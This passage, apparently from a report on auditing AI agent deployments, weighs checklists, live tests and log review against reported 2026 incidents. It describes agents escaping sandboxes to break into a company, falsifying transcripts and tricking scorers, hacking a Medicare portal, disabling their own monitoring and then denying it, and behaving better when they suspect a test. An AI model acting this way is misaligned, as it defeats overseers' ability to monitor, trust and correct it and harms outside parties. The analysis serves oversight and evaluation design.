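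Isolation was the first control to fail. A checklist would probably have missed this because the sandboxes existed. A tester who tried to pass a message from one sandbox to another through every service they shared would have had a much better chance of catching it. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, so anyone reviewing the network's logs should have had plenty to see. But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat.

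The agents' own transcripts were weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsifications were always small, and when the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer rather than people. This is another reason to keep logs where the agents can't write to them.

A product index could not have recorded the weakness, since it covers what customers can use. The AI Safety Index does cover how developers monitor their own models internally, and it ranked OpenAI second using evidence from shortly before the break-in. The incident shows that a highly ranked company can still have a serious failure a few weeks later. It doesn't refute the ranking, because one incident at one company can't show whether lower-ranked companies have more failures.

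In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that no one then believed it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Albanese also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to disclose the breach, which Kobie (2026) says took months in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

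This case concerns two controls: limits on which outside systems an agent may enter, and a procedure for notifying the people affected. Many companies could tick "incident response plan" and still take months to notify those people. A better checklist would check for a deadline, a named person and a way to reach an outside organisation that isn't a customer. A drill could measure the time from the first alert to the notice. A log review could reveal the access, but explaining the delay requires a separate record of who knew what and on which day.

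In the October cases, agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. It had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

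A checklist completed on 2 October would have correctly recorded that monitoring was in place. It is more useful to check whether the agent can change its own monitor. After the change, the alert log would have looked reassuring, because a monitor that is off raises no alarms. A company can catch this by sending a harmless test alert every hour and investigating when one doesn't arrive, or by reviewing changes to the monitor's settings. Asking the agent would have produced a false answer in one of the two cases.

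| Incident | Checklist | Live test | Log review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unlikely to help; the sandboxes existed | Try to pass messages between sandboxes | Network logs; transcripts less reliably |
| Medicare portal | Only with a notification deadline and contact | Time a drill up to the notice | Access logs, plus a record of who knew and when |
| Weakened monitoring | Only if it asks who can switch monitoring off | Send regular test alerts | Log of settings changes; an empty alert log misleads |

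The right test is easy to design after the event, but a real assessor would have had to choose these tests from hundreds of possible ones. OpenAI's remedies after the July break-in are also broader than any one test. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups them under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Alignment, meaning whether the model tries to do what people intend, barely appears in most lists of controls for deployers, who can't change it.

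### When the model suspects a test

Live tests, which look like the best evidence in the table above, rely on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

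A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the same model, notes that Anthropic's own audits linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for another recent model. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave, which readers need in order to correct the score.

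A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be. The researcher gave two Claude models a task on which they were known to cheat, with and without one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
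| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less in both columns, so the order is the same. But its lead is 23 points without the line and 46 with it, so a buyer who saw only the results of an obvious test would think the improvement was twice as large. With other numbers, the order could reverse. Suppose agent X misbehaves in 10% of cases whether or not it suspects a test, while agent Y misbehaves in 2% when it suspects one and 20% when it doesn't. Y would score better on an obvious test but misbehave more in actual use. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task.

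A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During one of AISI's security tests in July, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. A model's belief that it is being tested is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a pass than to excuse a failure.

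A model's written reasoning can show that it suspects a test, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing it down, a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

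This matters less for tests of hard limits than for tests of behaviour, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't affect whether the gateway holds a $101 refund. To test the agent's judgement, such as whether it can tell an honest complaint from a false one, the retailer could copy real complaints, change the details and mix them into ordinary traffic. If an index combines both kinds of test in a single score, readers can't tell which part a model could have inflated because it suspected a test.

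### When the score becomes the target

People also change their behaviour in response to a test. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law and usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose retailers with a high share of documented approvals have fewer wrong refunds because careful companies document their work. If an insurer then offers a discount for 99% documented approvals, every retailer can reach 99% by telling staff to click through approvals faster. The figure rises everywhere and no longer separates careful retailers from careless ones.

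Similarly, when the agents in the July break-in couldn't solve a task, they tried to trick the scorer into marking it as solved.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the organisational version in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the system meant to control it, and organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The audited paperwork may stop matching the real work, as with the backdated risk assessments in Janssen's workbook. Or the audit may change the work, as when customer-service staff spend so long recording reasons for approval that they stop looking at the photographs. In either case, the audit can become a ritual that reassures people. This happens more easily when a vendor can choose its own auditor.

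Scores can still be useful after companies start caring about them. How far a score can drift from what it measures depends on how easily a company can raise it without improving anything. For example, writing a policy is easy, but it is hard to fake stopping an agent within five minutes of an alert when someone else picks the time. A retailer that trains for that drill is also training for a real emergency.

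Random sampling works in a similar way, because the retailer can't prepare the cases in advance. If a share *p* of refunds is wrong and an assessor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of transactions are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the retailer picks the 150 itself, the chance may be close to zero. The sample should come from the payment company's list rather than the agent's log.

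Sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. If one refund in 10,000 is a $500 payment triggered by a hidden instruction, 150 random checks have about a 1.5% chance of including one. To test for such failures, the assessor has to try to trigger one by planting a complaint on an ordinary working day. An unannounced drill that halts refunds for ten minutes also disrupts service for honest customers, and staff who sit through too many drills may start to ignore alerts. The planted complaint also has to look like any other, because a night-shift supervisor who recognises a drill may respond differently than in a real incident. AISI has the same problem with models that recognise a test.
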